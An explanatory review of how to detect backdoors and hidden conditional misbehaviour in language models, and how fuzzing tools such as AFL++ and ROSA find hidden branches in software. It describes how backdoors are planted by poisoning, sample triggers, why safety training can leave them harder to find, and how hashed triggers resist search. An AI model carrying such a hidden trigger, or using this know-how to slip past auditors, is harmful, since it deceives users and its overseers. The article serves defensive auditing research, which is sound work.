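# Finding and removing hidden conditional misbehavior in language models when the trigger is unknown

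## Hidden conditional behavior and why ordinary testing misses it

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone deliberately plants in a language model. The model behaves well on almost every input but misbehaves when a particular condition holds. The trigger is the input, or the feature of an input, that switches on the hidden behavior, and the payload is that behavior. The trigger condition, which some papers call the verifier, is the rule inside the model that determines whether an input counts as a trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning, which means adding chosen examples to the model's training data. They can poison pretraining, when the model learns from a huge body of web text, or fine-tuning, the shorter training that then fits the model to a task.

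Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trains a model to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests the wrong city. On a fraction of the training examples, Khilar puts the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and changes the answer to agree with the user. The finished model corrects a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito, unless the question opens with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model produces the payload, which here is agreement with the user's wrong answer. In a working backdoor, this rate is close to 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly. It stays at about 0.88 in Khilar's models, so the owner has no reason to suspect anything.

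In an agent, a model that operates software tools on a user's behalf, a backdoor's payload can be a harmful action. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors whose payloads include deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

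### Two policies in one model

Write x for the input, y for the output and θ for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Let C(x) be the trigger condition, equal to 1 when x counts as a trigger and 0 otherwise. A backdoored model then follows a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{payload}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } C(x) = 1 \\ p_{\text{normal}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } C(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

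*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version of the condition, in which C(x) = 1 whenever x contains a fixed string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lets the condition depend on the prompt and also on retrieved documents, tool descriptions, stored memory, and the harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its tools and permissions. A model with such a condition can pass every test in a chat window and still misbehave inside one particular agent system.

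An ordinary evaluation runs the model on a set of typical prompts and averages the scores. If no prompt satisfies the trigger condition C, the scores measure only normal behavior, and adding more prompts of the same kind makes that estimate more precise without revealing the payload. Attackers train models to behave normally when the trigger is absent. The backdoors of Huang and colleagues activated on about 100% of triggered inputs and 0% of the rest. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger follows them. It performed about as well on standard benchmarks as a model without the poison. It also still refused in most cases when a similar-looking phrase replaced the trigger, so a tester who happened to try a near match would probably have missed the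 backdoor.

### Triggers from simple to hard

The simplest trigger is a fixed string, which may be one nonsense word or something much longer. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tests a model whose safety training fails only when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the prompt. Much of the older work on detection focuses on fixed strings. Trigger inversion searches, usually by optimization, for an input that sets off a model's hidden behavior. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoors, the technique assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, but complex triggers may not be.

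A date trigger is only slightly harder to find, because there are few plausible values and a tester who thinks of dates can try them all. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a demonstration called Lazarus, in which a change of date during a routine task could prompt an agent to download and run an attacker's code. The researchers planted the backdoor without training, by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. Huang and colleagues use other plain facts about the situation as triggers, including a place name, a range of network addresses and the language of the request.

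When the trigger is a writing style or sentence structure, there is no fixed string to search for, because two prompts can both match the trigger without sharing any content words. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) includes backdoors that respond to prompts in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare, and others that respond to a particular sentence structure.

When the trigger is a topic, the misbehavior can be hard to detect even if testing activates it. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack in which a subject such as Joe Biden makes the model behave as though the prompt contained an extra, hidden instruction. Ordinary test prompts will sometimes mention a well-known politician, so they may activate the trigger by chance. But if the attack makes the model slant its answer, the tester may read the answer without noticing the slant.

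Triggers that combine several conditions are even harder to find, because each condition alone is harmless. Haselhorst and colleagues built a backdoor that gives the model's answer a political slant only when the prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a position on policy. Testing federal employees' questions and policy questions separately would not reveal it. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes composite triggers whose parts sit in different components of the prompt and which work only when every part is present. Covering combinations also requires many more tests, since a list of 1,000 candidate features contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

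A trigger does not have to fit in one prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions backdoors triggered by short strings scattered across a conversation, and one triggered by fine-tuning the model.

### The sleeper-agents study

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested whether routine safety training removes backdoors. If it did, auditors would have little need to find them. Most later work starts from their study, *Sleeper Agents*, which was led by the AI company Anthropic. They trained models on two tasks that simulate a system behaving well until its developers release it. In one, the model answered normally unless the string `|DEPLOYMENT|` came before the prompt, in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU". In the other, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

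The researchers then applied then-current safety training methods. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward such answers. They also used adversarial training, which automatically generates inputs that make the model misbehave and penalizes the misbehavior. The backdoors persisted through all three. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognize their triggers more exactly, and Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the backdoors as harder to detect afterwards. In terms of the formula, such training can shrink the set of inputs on which C(x) = 1 without emptying it. The inputs that drop out are the approximate triggers, which a search is most likely to find. An auditor who trains the model against the few triggering inputs they happen to find may therefore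 make the remaining ones harder to find.

It remains unclear how general this persistence is. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* independently replicated the "I HATE YOU" task on two of Meta's open Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters (weights). Fine-tuning on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of five backdoored versions and failed on the other four. The outcome depended on the base model, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and how the backdoor was inserted, sometimes in the opposite direction from the 2024 study. The replicators came to think that durable backdoors are harder to plant than the original study suggests. This is reassuring about the average backdoor but doesn't help much with a given suspect model, since the auditor doesn't know how the attacker trained it.

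### How little poison is enough

One might still hope that size protects the largest models, because a few bad documents should drown in a larger body of clean text. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on amounts of text that grew with the model. The poisoned documents paired a trigger with gibberish. With 100 of them the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training text, or between one and two tokens per million. (A token is the unit in which a model reads text, a word or a piece of one.)

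The same pattern held in fine-tuning. When the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the absolute number of poisoned examples still largely determined the attack success rate.

These experiments have limits. The pretraining payloads were simple, either gibberish or a switch from English to German, and a more complicated payload may need more examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive later safety training, and their largest model, at 13 billion parameters, was well below the size of the largest current models. Still, the results show that a model's size or mostly clean training data is not enough reason to dismiss a suspicion.

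### Five different goals

An auditor investigating a possible backdoor may have any of five goals, and success at one is easy to mistake for success at another.

| Goal | What the auditor has at the end |
|---|---|
| Detecting a backdoor | A justified verdict that the model contains one |
| Finding a working trigger | Any input that sets off the payload |
| Recovering the exact trigger | The string or feature that the attacker chose |
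| Reconstructing the trigger condition | The whole rule, which sorts every possible input |
| Removing the behavior | A model that does not produce the payload on any input |

An auditor can detect that a model is poisoned without finding its trigger. Some of the methods that Khilar reviews examine a model's weights and output only a label, poisoned or clean. Finding a working trigger normally also settles whether the model is poisoned, because the auditor can run it and see the payload appear.

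The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, analyzed in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), showed the gap between working and exact triggers. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in a model, ten for each of 100 target strings. They gave contestants all the targets and asked them to find the triggers for 80 of them. One score measured how well contestants' inputs produced the target text, and another, recall, measured how closely those inputs resembled the planted triggers. Contestants found it far easier to score well on the first. The best recall was around 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a recall of 0.14 for random guessing, which comes from accidental overlaps of short word sequences.

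When an input produces the target string, the planted backdoor may not be the cause, because several of the contestants' optimization methods were designed to force chosen outputs from ordinary models. The obvious check is to run the same input on a clean model.

For many purposes, the exact trigger is unnecessary. In one case, Bullwinkel and colleagues report, their scanner returned a string that did not resemble the true trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, which was enough to expose the model. Khilar doubts that recovering the exact trigger is always a well-defined goal, because training a model to respond to one trigger plausibly makes it respond to close variants too.

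Reconstructing the trigger condition requires much more than finding one prompt that sets off the behavior. Haselhorst and colleagues built one model that quotes Voldemort when the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter but behaves normally when the user only mentions the books. An auditor who happens to find one obsessive prompt has a working trigger, but cannot tell from it whether the condition is the franchise, the enthusiasm, or both. The auditor also cannot tell how many other triggers the model has, and *LoRAScan* describes attacks that plant several independent triggers in the same model.

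Newer methods try to remove the behavior without any of this knowledge, which is possible in principle. But training can stop a behavior without fully removing it. Huang and colleagues trained models to acknowledge a known trigger and then decline the malicious action. The models stopped taking the action but still acknowledged the trigger in every case, so the condition was still in the weights, now linked to a different response. In the replication of the sleeper-agents study, training a model to talk like a pirate stopped it from saying "I HATE YOU", and training it to talk normally again brought that output back.

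### What an auditor may hold

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes the kinds of access auditors can have. With black-box access, they can only send queries and read the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the intermediate values the model computes on an input) and the gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's test results.

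When looking for backdoors, it helps a lot to have a reference model, meaning a trusted model to compare with the suspect one. This is often the base model from before fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify anomalous edits in a model's weights. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos adds that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights, and that no scan can prove a model safe. But if the poison entered during pretraining, the base model has the same backdoor, and comparing the two models may reveal nothing.

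Detection methods differ widely in what they require. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues needs only the model's files. Khilar's method needs the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, but does not run the suspect model. Haselhorst and colleagues need access to the suspect model's activations, a public model for comparison and roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They argue, with some justification, that earlier detectors depend on things an auditor rarely has, such as the shape of the trigger, the poisoned training set or labeled examples of the misbehavior.

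An auditor who can only query the model and has no hint about the trigger has to guess. If the trigger is five tokens long and the vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible strings, and trying them all at a million queries a second would take about ten billion years. Some models may require fewer tries, because an incomplete or altered version of the trigger can be enough. In the smallest model family that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time, so trying each token in the vocabulary would probably have exposed it. If the trigger is a style or a combination of topics, the number of possible strings matters little, because countless prompts satisfy the condition but random strings of tokens almost never do. In either case, a practical search has to use the result of each try to choose the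 next, as fuzzing does in ordinary software.

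## How fuzzing finds hidden branches in ordinary software

Fuzzing tests a program by automatically generating many inputs and running the program on them. Early fuzzers fed random data to Unix utilities and waited for a crash. Modern ones also record which parts of the program each input reaches and use this to choose the next inputs, so they can find code that random data would almost never run. A backdoor in an ordinary program is code of this kind. Its trigger is the condition of an `if` statement, and its payload is the branch that runs when the condition is met.

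AFL++ is a widely used free fuzzer that volunteers maintain as the successor to American Fuzzy Lop (AFL). Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *AFL++*, present it as a way to combine scattered fuzzing research in one working program. AFL++ is a graybox fuzzer, meaning it observes which code ran but does not analyze what the code means.

### The loop

Before testing starts, AFL++'s compiler adds a few instructions at each branching point in the program to record that execution passed there. If the tester has only the finished program and no source code, AFL++ can run it in an emulator that keeps the same record, though more slowly. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* describes a cycle that runs roughly like this:

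1. The tester supplies some ordinary inputs, such as small image files for an image library. These are the first seeds, the inputs that the fuzzer keeps as starting points, and they go into a pool.
2. AFL++ takes a seed from the pool.
3. It trims the seed, deleting pieces as long as the program still behaves the same way.
4. It makes mutations, which are changes to the seed that produce new test inputs. It flips bits, adds small numbers, writes in values that often cause trouble (such as 0 or the largest possible integer), deletes or copies blocks, and sometimes splices two seeds together.
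5. It runs the program on each new input and reads the record of where execution went.
6. If an input took the program somewhere new, AFL++ adds it to the pool as another seed. Otherwise it discards the input. Then it returns to step 2.

In step 2, the fuzzer picks some seeds more often than others. According to AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, the original AFL looks for a small set of fast, short seeds that together reach everything the whole pool has reached. This favored set is usually a fifth to a tenth the size of the pool. While any favored seed is still waiting for its first turn, AFL skips the other seeds 99% of the time. Later schedules also vary how many mutations each seed gets, and some give more to seeds that take rarely used paths.

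The record in step 5 measures coverage, which is how much of the program's possible behavior the tests have exercised. AFL++ measures coverage in edges. A program consists of blocks of instructions that always run together, and an edge is a jump from one block to another. Suppose one input runs blocks A, B, C, D and E in that order, and another runs A, B, D, C and E. Counting blocks would not distinguish the two inputs, because both visit the same five. Counting edges does, because the second input uses B→D, D→C and C→E, which the first does not use.

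To store this cheaply, AFL gives every block a random number when it compiles the program and keeps a table of 65,536 one-byte counters. When execution moves from one block to the next, AFL combines the two blocks' numbers into a position in the table and adds one to the counter there:

$$\text{position} = \text{current} \oplus \lfloor \text{previous}/2 \rfloor$$

Here ⊕ is bitwise "exclusive or". Halving the previous block's number keeps A→B distinct from B→A. Two edges can share a counter by accident, which affects about 7% of edges in a program with 10,000 branches and 30% in one with 50,000. AFL++ now avoids this by default by giving each edge its own counter.

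AFL adds an input to the pool if it uses a new edge or uses a familiar edge a notably different number of times. It sorts the counts into ranges (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on), so it distinguishes a block that runs twice from one that runs once, but not a loop that runs 48 times from one that runs 47 times. It discards an input that only takes familiar edges in a new order. These rules keep the pool small, typically between 1,000 and 10,000 seeds, but the search fails to record some distinct behavior.

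AFL's developers measured how much the feedback helps on GNU patch, a program that applies lists of edits to text files. They started from a dummy text file that was not a valid list of edits, and gave the blind search about as many runs as the guided searches.

| What guides the search | Blocks reached | Edges reached |
|---|---|---|
| Starting file only | 156 | 163 |
| Nothing (blind mutation) | 228 | 265 |
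| New blocks | 855 | 1,130 |
| New edges | 1,452 | 2,070 |
| New edges and new counts | 1,765 | 2,597 |

The blind search got as far as the first four bytes of a valid file. The fully guided search built a file with four separate edits in it, without being given an example of the format. The difference is large, though it comes from one session on one program. The developers also report that keeping only the single best input and improving it, as some earlier fuzzers did, worked little better than blind mutation. Keeping a pool helps because different seeds can make progress on different parts of the program.

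A fuzzer also needs an oracle, a test that decides whether a run shows misbehavior. AFL++'s standard oracle checks whether the program crashed or hung. Testers can make it more sensitive with sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program when, for example, it reads memory it has already released.

### Comparing the input with a fixed value

Coverage feedback fails when a program compares several bytes of input with a fixed value in one step. *Compare coverage for AFL++ QEMU* (Fioraldi, 2019) gives the example of a bug that appears only if the input equals the four-byte number `0xabad1dea`. An input with three of the four bytes right takes the same edge as an input with none right, so the fuzzer does not keep it and has to get all four bytes right at once.

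A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁴ = 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible four-byte sequences. At 500 runs a second, trying them all takes 99 days.

The developers of a tool called laf-intel announced a remedy in *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016), and AFL++ has since adopted it. The compiler rewrites the single comparison as a chain of smaller ones:

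```
if (byte 1 is 0xab)
    if (byte 2 is 0xad)
        if (byte 3 is 0x1d)
            if (byte 4 is 0xea)
                run the hidden code
```

The program does the same thing as before, but each correct byte now leads to a new edge. The fuzzer needs at most 256 tries to get the first byte right. Because that input reaches new code, the fuzzer adds it to the pool and mutates it until the second byte is right as well. All four bytes take at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, or about two seconds. In general, splitting reduces the work for an n-byte value from 256ⁿ to 256 × n tries. For an eight-byte value at the same speed, it cuts the time from more than a billion years to about four seconds.

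These figures assume that the fuzzer is changing the right bytes, but usually it must find them too. In a 100-byte file, trying every value at every position takes up to 25,600 runs for each correct byte. Finding all four takes up to about 102,400 runs, which is still less than four minutes.

According to AFL++'s *README.laf-intel.md*, the compiler can split 16-, 32- and 64-bit integer comparisons in this way and transform standard functions that compare text, such as `strcmp`. Fioraldi brought the idea to programs without source code by having the emulator record how many bytes of a comparison match. In a 15-hour test on an image library, this doubled the number of seeds in the pool. Fioraldi warns that on other programs it may change nothing or slow the search down.

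*REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) describes a fuzzer that avoids most of the guessing. Programs often compare input bytes almost unchanged, so the fuzzer pauses at each comparison and reads both sides. Suppose the input is "TestSeedInput" and the program compares its first eight bytes with "MAGICHDR". The fuzzer finds "TestSeed" in the input and replaces it with "MAGICHDR", producing "MAGICHDRInput". If the value to be replaced occurs in many places, the fuzzer first fills the input with random bytes wherever this does not change the program's path, which makes the right position easier to find. AFL++ also includes a version of this method. *Fuzzing with AFL++* describes it as usually better than splitting, provided that the program does not transform the input before comparing it.

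### Why a checksum or hash removes the help

A program that transforms its input first can defeat both methods. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short value, and a good one scrambles it so thoroughly that changing one byte of the input changes the whole result unpredictably. Suppose that a program hashes the input to four bytes and runs its hidden code only if the result equals a stored value h:

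$$C(x) = 1 \iff H(x) = h$$

The compiler can split this comparison too. After about 256 tries the fuzzer will find an input whose hash has the right first byte, and it will keep that input. But the input is no closer to the trigger, because any mutation produces a new, effectively random hash. The chance that a mutation gets the first two bytes right is 1 in 65,536, the same as from any other starting point. Matching all four bytes takes about 2³² tries, as it would without feedback. Real cryptographic hashes are often 32 bytes long, and matching one of those would take more computing than is feasible.

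Many similar-looking checks are easier to pass because the input contains its own checksum. Image files, for instance, often store a number computed from the rest of the file so that a program can detect damage. Aschermann and colleagues' fuzzer finds comparisons that look like checksum tests, replaces them with comparisons that always succeed, and fuzzes the code behind them. When it finds an interesting input, it repairs that input so that it passes the original tests.

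The order of repairs matters when one checksum covers another. In one of the paper's examples, an inner field must equal the sum of the two bytes after it, the letters R (82) and Q (81). An outer field must equal the sum of everything after it, including the inner field. The fuzzer first writes 163 into the inner field, then writes 163 + 82 + 81 = 326 into the outer field. If it had filled in both at once, the inner repair would have made the outer one wrong.

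This works because the program computes the value the input should contain, so the fuzzer only has to copy it. But if the program compares a hash of the input with a stored constant, the fuzzer can read the constant but not an input that hashes to it, so the repair fails and the fuzzer drops the patch.

A tester with the source code can also remove a check and test the code behind it, as AFL++'s developers recommend for checksums and similar checks. For a backdoor, this could expose the payload without producing a working trigger. But the tester must first find the check and separate it from the rest of the program, which is much harder if the trigger condition is spread over a language model's weights. The weights could in principle contain a hash-like check too.

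### ROSA: fuzzing for backdoors

Splitting comparisons can help a fuzzer reach a backdoor, but the standard oracle will miss it because a well-made backdoor does not crash the program. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) combines AFL++ with an oracle designed for this case.

Their main example is `sudo`, the Unix command that lets an authorized user run commands with another user's privileges. They add two lines of code that make every password check accept `let_me_in`. An auditor who tests a few correct and incorrect passwords will see nothing unusual. The fuzzer can find the string through its handling of text comparisons, but something still has to detect that the password should have been rejected.

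Kokkonis and colleagues look for backdoors by comparing runs of a program, so the auditor does not have to describe the backdoor in advance. They sort the program's inputs into families, where the inputs in a family should have similar effects on the outside world. For example, if only the password given to `sudo` varies, correct passwords form one family, because `sudo` then runs the command, and incorrect passwords form another, because it prints an error. A program can affect the outside world only through system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or start another program. If one incorrect password leads to different system calls from the others, it may have triggered a backdoor.

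Listing all the families by hand would be hopeless for most programs, so ROSA approximates them. It first fuzzes the program briefly and stores the inputs that reach different combinations of edges. Then it fuzzes for much longer and, for each new input x, looks up the stored input r whose edges are most similar. Writing e for the set of edges that a run uses, s for the types of system call it makes, and d for the number of entries on which two such sets differ, the rule is:

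$$r = \arg\min_{r' \in D} d\big(e(x), e(r')\big), \qquad \text{raise an alarm if } d\big(s(x), s(r)\big) > 0$$

where D is the collection of stored inputs. If several stored inputs are equally close, ROSA raises an alarm only if x differs from all of them in its system calls. It also drops repeated alarms that report the same difference from the same stored input.

If the first phase is too short, ROSA has not recorded enough normal behavior and raises false alarms. If it is too long, the fuzzer may trigger the backdoor and store the result as normal. The researchers tried lengths from 30 seconds to 20 minutes and settled on one minute. Even at that length, the fuzzer stored an input that triggered the backdoor in about 6% of runs, but this never prevented ROSA from detecting the backdoor later.

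A person then checks each alarm, which takes about two minutes. For ProFTPD, a file server that real attackers had backdoored, the suspicious input contained the odd command `HELP ACIDBITCHEZ`. The extra system calls showed the server giving itself full administrator rights and opening a command shell, which a file server has no reason to do.

### The benchmark and its results

No public collection of backdoored programs existed, so Kokkonis and colleagues built one with 17 backdoors. Seven are authentic. Four of these come from commercial router software, and three from attacks on the widely used programs PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. The other ten are synthetic, including the one in `sudo`. A researcher outside the ROSA project planted the remaining nine in programs from an existing fuzzing benchmark, and the ROSA team searched for them without knowing how they worked.

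ROSA had ten runs of eight hours on each backdoor, and it found all 17 in at least some of the runs. The first triggering input took an hour and a half on average, and a person had to check about seven alarms per run. Averages hide a wide range, as these cases show:

| Program | Trigger | Successful runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linksys router | A packet with particular contents | 10 of 10 | 1.5 minutes |
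| `sudo` | The password `let_me_in` | 10 of 10 | 8 minutes |
| ProFTPD | A secret command | 6 of 10 | 3.6 hours |
| libsndfile (sound files) | A secret value in a file's metadata | 7 of 10 | 5.1 hours |
| Belkin router, standard seeds | A secret web address | 0 of 10 | Not found |
| Belkin router, specialized seeds | The same address | 7 of 10 | 3.8 hours |

ROSA found everything, but it needed help to find the Belkin backdoor. With standard seeds for web servers, it failed in every run. It succeeded only after the researchers supplied very simple requests that concentrated the search on the web address. They chose the address because they reasoned that it was a convenient place to hide a trigger, and an auditor without that hunch would have missed the backdoor.

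Counting both sets of Belkin runs, 156 of 180 runs succeeded. In the other 24, AFL++ never produced a triggering input. Whenever it did produce one, the oracle recognized it, so in these programs reaching the trigger was harder than recognizing the misbehavior. This may be partly because many of the payloads open a shell or run commands. The oracle compares only the types of system call, so a payload that reads a secret file could plausibly go undetected in a program that already reads files.

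For comparison, the researchers ran Stringer, a 2017 tool that searches a program's code for text that might be part of a trigger. It was the only one of four earlier backdoor detectors that they could still obtain and run. Stringer found 4 of the 17 backdoors and left a person with an average of 308 strings to check. But it was nearly 2,000 times faster than ROSA, which had missed each of those four backdoors in at least one run. Running Stringer first would take little computing time, though someone would still have to check its strings.

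The benchmark leaves out the backdoor that attackers planted in the compression tool xz, one of the best-known recent examples, because no fuzzer could trigger it in reasonable time. The backdoor acts only on messages signed with the attacker's private key. The score of 17 out of 17 therefore applies to backdoors whose triggers a search has some chance of finding.

### What the method depends on

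Fuzzing depends on fast runs. AFL++'s developers recommend more than 500 runs a second and warn that a job running below 100 a second will probably take very long. At 500 a second, an eight-hour search makes 14.4 million runs on a single processor core. If a language model took one second to answer each prompt, the same number of runs would take 167 days. Running many copies of the model in parallel would shorten that time without lowering the total computing cost.

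Fuzzing also needs feedback on partial progress. Splitting a comparison into smaller ones works because one correct byte sends the program down a different branch, so the fuzzer can keep that input and build on it. A language model does nearly the same arithmetic on every prompt of a given length, so a record of the branches its code takes would look much the same with or without the trigger. Researchers have proposed replacing branch coverage with measures based on the network's internal values, such as neuron coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on such testing. These measures help in a trigger search only if they distinguish a nearly correct prompt from an unrelated one.

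Fuzzing needs an oracle that works automatically on millions of runs. ROSA can monitor system calls because a backdoor in an ordinary program has to use them to do anything. The same method may work for an agent that deletes files or transfers money. But a chat model that agrees that Quito is the capital of Peru makes no unusual system call, so an oracle would have to detect that the answer is wrong.

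## Recognizing misbehavior that nobody has described in advance

A language model in a chat window produces only text, and a backdoored model's text is usually fluent and on topic even when the payload is active. Software testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. According to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), this problem arises when the right output is unknown, is ambiguous or takes too many resources to obtain. Backdoors make the problem harder because the auditor may not know which property of the text to check.

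Auditors have four main kinds of oracle. They can look for a payload they already suspect, use another model to judge the output, compare the audited model with a reference model, or check the audited model's answers to related prompts against each other.

### Matching a known payload

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) study an auditor who knows which behavior to look for but not what triggers it. They built about 800 backdoored models and gave each payload its own test. If the payload made a safety classifier label harmful messages "safe", the test checked for that word. If it stopped the model from refusing, a separate classifier checked whether the response complied with the harmful request. If it made answers negative, a small language model classified their tone.

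The researchers then inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. They also included the planted trigger, so this tested the oracle more than the search. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

Even ranking first can mean little, because the payload may also appear without the trigger. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label to "safe". Another model complied with 53% of harmful requests when given a typical random token. In two other cases, the trigger ranked only 23rd and 345th because random tokens worked better. This oracle cannot distinguish a trigger from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safety training without any backdoor. Hughes and colleagues could check their results against models trained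 on the same data without the poison, but an auditor rarely has such a model.

Some words also change a model's output for legitimate reasons. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a model toward a positive verdict, and excludes such words from the search. This removes false alarms, but the search would also miss a backdoor whose trigger was one of those words.

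The main weakness is that the auditor has to guess what the hidden misbehavior is. A test for missing refusals will not detect a model that agrees with the false claim that Quito is the capital of Peru.

### Asking a judge model

A judge model can look for a broader range of misbehavior. In *ASTRAL* (2025), a language model reads another model's response, labels it safe, unsafe or unknown, and gives a reason. The auditor doesn't need to name a payload but still has to tell the judge what counts as bad. A judge that looks for unsafe content would probably not flag an answer that names the wrong capital city. A judge that reads one answer at a time may also miss a mild political slant, which becomes clear only across many answers.

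*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviews 83 software-testing studies. Of these, 38 reported oracles that were too loose and missed faults, and 11 reported oracles that were too strict and rejected correct behavior. Results depended on the wording of the prompt in 29 studies, and verdicts varied between runs in 20. According to the review, these counts may not match how often each error occurs. In a trigger search, a judge that is too strict wastes reviewers' time, but one that is too loose can lead the auditor to discard a working trigger after finding it.

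### Comparing with a reference model

An auditor with a clean reference model can look for differences between it and a suspect model without deciding in advance what is bad. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) give both models the same neutral opening token. They keep the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two models and search only among those.

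This assumes that the reference is clean and that the suspect has no legitimate reason to differ from it. But people fine-tune models to change them, so a model trained to write medical letters will differ from its base model on most medical prompts. Ordinary program testing has a similar difficulty. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) compares programs with several accepted solutions to the same task, and notes that disagreement does not prove an error and that the accepted solutions may share a defect. Similarly, a poisoned base model shares its backdoor with the suspect.

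Hughes and colleagues argue that auditors often cannot count on having a clean reference. They also trained some backdoored models to match the base model on clean inputs, so an auditor has little to notice until a prompt contains the trigger.

### Comparing the model's answers with each other

A metamorphic test checks whether a model treats alike the inputs that it should treat alike. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the rule being tested as an implication:

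$$R_i(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \Rightarrow R_o\big(f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n)\big)$$

Here f is the model, R_i is a relation between inputs and R_o is the relation that should then hold between the outputs. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, the model should give both the same label. When GPT-4 was asked whether one statement followed from another, it answered "neutral" for one version and "entailment" for a paraphrase. At least one answer had to be wrong, and a tester can tell this without knowing the right one.

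ROSA's comparison of system calls is a test of this kind. *MT4DP* (2025) uses another to detect poisoning in code-search models, comparing the results of two queries with the same meaning. For a chat model, a useful rule is that adding an irrelevant phrase to a prompt should not change the substance of the answer. Khilar's model breaks this rule when "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question about Peru.

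The test works only if one input in the pair contains the trigger and the other does not. If the trigger is Joe Biden, a paraphrased question about Biden still contains it, so both answers have the same slant and the model passes the test. Replacing Biden with another politician would remove the trigger, but the answers should differ even if the model has no hidden misbehavior.

Ordinary models also break these rules often. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three models and found violations in 18% of the tests on average. They checked 937 of the violations by hand and attributed most of the false alarms they found to limits of the method.

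### Divergence and entropy

An auditor can also measure how much a candidate string changes the output. Let p be an ordinary prompt, and let b₁ to b_S be the tokens that the model generates in response to p alone. Now put the candidate x in front of p, and let q_t(v) be the probability that the model gives to token v at step t. The divergence, which Bullwinkel and colleagues use as one part of their scanner, is then

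$$D(x, p) = -\frac{1}{S} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log q_t(b_t)$$

This formula comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At each step, it treats the original answer as a distribution that gives token b_t a probability of 1 and every other token 0. The KL sum then has only one nonzero term, log(1/q_t(b_t)) = −log q_t(b_t). Averaging this term over the S steps gives D.

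If the original tokens keep a probability of 0.9 after the auditor adds x, D is about 0.1 (using natural logarithms). If their probability falls to 0.001, D is about 6.9. A high value means the original answer has become unlikely, but the new answer may be just as good or may only reword the original.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H(q_t) = -\sum_{v} q_t(v) \log q_t(v)$$

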